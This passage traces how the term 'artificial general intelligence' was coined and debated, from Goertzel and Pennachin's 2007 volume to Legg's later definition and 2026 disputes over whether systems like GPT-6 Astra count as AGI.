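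Their other objection was that philosophers already used the term "strong AI". For John Searle, it is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. Two people could agree about everything a program did and still disagree about whether it had a mind. Using the term for a kind of software would have drawn its builders into that dispute whenever they described their work. The editors, Goertzel and Pennachin, still used the term in the volume's preface, where they mention scientists who believe in "the fundamental possibility of strong AI".

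In the preface, the editors also argued against "human-level intelligence", a phrase that organisers of small academic workshops had begun to use. They pointed out that people are much better at some tasks than at others, so there is no obvious single level for a machine to reach, especially if its design has nothing to do with the brain. In a talk published early that year, Goertzel (2007) added that the phrase "sets the goal too low", because he did not think humans were very intelligent compared with all the minds that could exist. Bennett (2025) similarly calls definitions that tie AGI to human performance intuitive but anthropocentric and hard to quantify.

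This objection is reasonable, but the editors' replacement also had a problem. They pointed to mathematical work by Marcus Hutter and Schmidhuber as a clearer account of general intelligence, while admitting that it offered no practical way to build a generally intelligent system. The work also gave little help in deciding whether a particular program qualified.

Wang proposed "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order. The group rejected it because they expected Americans to read "GAI" as "gay". Wang's term was arguably the better answer to the conceptual argument, since it plainly describes one kind of artificial intelligence among others. "Artificial general intelligence" suggests an artificial version of an existing thing called general intelligence.

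### The link to psychology

By Goertzel's 2020 account, Legg and Voss reasoned that psychologists already had a concept of general intelligence, the g factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the g factor is the statistical factor behind this correlation. Goertzel listed the connection to the g factor as one of the strong points of the name "AGI", along with its obvious resemblance to "AI".

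The g factor, psychology's idea of a single general intelligence, gave the name "AGI" a scientific basis, but a disputed one. Noziglia told the mailing list that the idea of a single factor was "pretty much a dead letter", and that human intelligence consists of many tools for specific tasks. Pennachin and Goertzel conceded a good deal of this in their introduction, calling the g factor "quite controversial" and accepting that human intelligence is "not all that general". For example, people are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract, but much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further. She told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in nature.

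Goertzel sensibly replied to Noziglia that whether a system's intelligence is general has little to do with whether a single number can measure it. Humans are clearly more general than Deep Blue or the mathematics program Mathematica, whatever one thinks of IQ tests.

But if that is right, AGI does not depend on the g factor. The factor describes how people differ, and someone with a low score can still do far more kinds of things than Deep Blue. The connection made the name sound better but added little to its meaning.

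Goertzel has also criticised each of the three words:

- **"Artificial"** suggested a tool to him, and he hoped to build agents. He preferred "synthetic intelligence", a term his friend Joscha Bach likes.
- **"General"** promised too much, because every physical system is better at some problems than others. Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical design for a completely general intelligence, would need infinite computing power.
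- **"Intelligence"** had no agreed meaning. Legg and Hutter had collected more than 70 definitions of it.

Goertzel said in 2020 that the words in "artificial general intelligence" were "all bad", but that people with a technical background understood the term immediately. His worry about "general" is the easiest to answer, since he had told Noziglia that generality was a matter of degree. But if generality is a matter of degree, there is no obvious point at which a program becomes an AGI.

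### A respectable name

Noziglia's main charge was that Goertzel's group had chosen "AGI" to make the enterprise "sound scientific and legitimate". He thought they were really after artificial consciousness, and he believed no computer program could be conscious.

Goertzel replied that this was "somewhat true" of the choice of name, but he saw nothing wrong with it because he was not hiding how ambitious and speculative the research was. He joked that at 35 his idealism had limits, and that he would rather save it for keeping the AI design pure.

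The defence is mostly fair, since anybody who opened the book would learn in the preface that the contributors wanted to engineer general intelligence "in the short term". But Noziglia had a point about consciousness. Goertzel still thought it would arise in a machine without being specifically engineered, so he expected to build a conscious machine, and the new name didn't reflect this.

Critics still make a version of the charge. Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan", and *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) describes it as a vague term that helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in investment. The circumstances have changed since 2002, when a small group with very little money wanted journal editors to read its papers. A large company would find it harder to give Goertzel's answer that nobody was being misled, because so many definitions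 are now in use that investors and the public may not know which one the company means.

OpenAI has done little to clarify the term. When it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

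### Did the insult go away?

Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the name "AGI" appeared, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative" and that it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on limited problems. She pointed out that some of this supposedly limited work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field.

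Mitchell gave the same magazine a kinder account, saying that researchers used the term to get back to AI's original goal. But she told Science Friday that she was "not fond of the term", because she thinks it is ill-defined and based on the false assumption that humans have something like general intelligence.

Bryson and Mitchell can both be right, since one describes how the name felt to outsiders and the other what its users wanted. Wang supports both readings. He writes that many AGI researchers regard AGI as simply the original AI, and that they added the "G" because problem-specific work had "co-opted" the old label. This is very close to what Goertzel had meant by "real AI". The volume's preface likewise contrasts AGI with "run-of-the-mill" research, and puts "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks when referring to that research.

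The new name removed one insult, the implication in "Real AI" that everyone else's work was not real. Under "AGI", that work was called narrow AI, which is still AI. But the editors still ended their historical survey by saying that AGI, rather than narrow AI, was "properly the primary focus" of the field, a ranking that specialists would have disliked under any title.

It is hard to tell whether the milder name brought the benefits Goertzel wanted. He told Muehlhauser that reactions were generally positive and that the AGI conferences gave the subject more legitimacy. He also published a paper on AGI in *AI Magazine*, the field's mainstream periodical, with co-authors from firms such as IBM. But he admitted that nobody could know how the field would have developed without him.

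The name may also not have mattered much. In his 2007 talk, Goertzel estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference would now discuss human-level general intelligence, whereas five years earlier there had been no workshops on the subject. The mainstream workshops he was describing used "human-level intelligence", a name he disliked, so academic AI researchers were becoming more open to the goal without needing the term "AGI".

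### What happened to the definition

The first definitions of AGI were close to Goertzel's 2001 definition of real AI. Legg's present one is quite different:

| Definition | Abilities | Self and autonomy | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real AI (Goertzel, 2001) | General intelligence, with integrated cognition, perception and action | Self-awareness and autonomy | None |
| AGI, in the preface by Goertzel and Pennachin | Solving varied complex problems and learning to solve new ones | A reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control | None |
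| AGI, in the introduction by Pennachin and Goertzel | Solving varied complex problems in different domains | Autonomous control, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings | None in the main definition |
| "Minimal AGI", in Legg's Google DeepMind interview (December 2025) | The kinds of cognitive things people can typically do | Not mentioned | Typical human performance |

The rename did not immediately change the meaning. The editors kept the requirement for a self, and in the introduction they added feelings, which the 2001 definition had left out. But the name "AGI" refers only to generality, so people who picked up the term without reading the book had no reason to think that an AGI must understand itself or have its own goals. Legg, who knew the book, says the "G" is the part he finds interesting.

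The human standard is the larger change, because the editors had objected to it in "human-level intelligence". The introduction already used humans as a standard in places. It lists abilities for a system that would roughly emulate human general intelligence, starting with solving general problems "in the same sense that a human can", though the editors worried that the list was too anthropomorphic.

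Goertzel now uses a human standard himself. In Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, an interview after the release of GPT-5, he informally explained AGI as the ability to generalise beyond one's training about as well as people can. He still ranks humans fairly low on the scale, and gave his own inability to run a maze in 750 dimensions as an example.

Legg's test is more definite. He would give a system a large collection of tasks for which typical human performance was known, and failing any of them would disqualify it. A team would then spend a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot, and they could look inside the system during the search. If they found no such task, he would call the system an AGI for most practical purposes. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that can match the whole range of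 human thought, including the work of exceptional scientists and composers.

He needs a test like this because people now use "AGI" for a kind of machine. A rough description could be enough for a field of study, but what he calls a "category of artifacts" needs a definition. He thinks it was perhaps a mistake not to supply one.

The meaning of "AGI" may not have stayed fixed. Wang distinguishes several serious readings of the "G" alone. An AGI might be able to solve every problem that humans can solve, or every problem that a computer can solve in principle, as AIXI would. For Wang's own NARS, the standard is that a system can *try* to solve any problem it can represent. Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when robots kept struggling to handle objects, and later came to cover only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

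### "True" AGI

The name "AGI" emphasises generality, which makes it fairly easy to argue that language models qualify. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote in January 2026 that AGI had arrived because "the key word in Artificial General Intelligence is General". Unlike earlier AI systems, language models are not limited to one purpose.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google makes the same case in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were already general but could barely hold a conversation. Goertzel had drawn the same distinction for Noziglia, but he rejects the conclusion Agüera y Arcas draws from it.

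Some writers who deny that current AI is AGI have gone back to adjectives like "real". According to the summary of Welborn's (2026) HotAir commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Is Still Quite 'Dumb'*, AI still lacks "true artificial general intelligence". An EBSCO reference article also uses "true" when describing how OpenAI executives dismissed the idea that GPT-4 was an early AGI. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss argues that language models lack abilities essential for "true intelligence".

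These scattered examples show that people use "true AGI" to deny that existing systems count, but not how common this is. None of them contains the exact phrase "real AGI". The use of "true" is not entirely a revival, since Pennachin and Goertzel described Japan's Fifth Generation project as an attempt at "true artificial general intelligence" in the same book that introduced the new name.

Goertzel himself usually omits the adjective. He told Digital Disruption that the AI tools he used every day were "not remotely AGI", and complained that business and marketing people were trying to "fudge around" with the term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that a system able to do 95% of human jobs might count as AGI. Goertzel replied that a system could do this by training for every job, without being able to go far beyond its training. He argued in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial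 Network* that larger training runs were not producing the kinds of generalisation AGI researchers care about.

The clearest exception is TrueAGI, the name of one of the organisations he leads. A company name is not an argument, but this one implies a contrast with other people's AGI, much as "real AI" did with other people's AI.

His case against current systems has become harder to make. In September 2026 he told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. That month OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and that it had used Astra to formalise and verify the result. Goertzel was talking about Astra, but it would be strange to call the unreleased model uncreative.

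*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel also leads, responded to Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said that AGI had arrived. It pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test, then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, without arguing over who had the true version of AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The organisation behind the puzzles had warned that even a perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI, and the society acknowledged that no generally accepted test exists.
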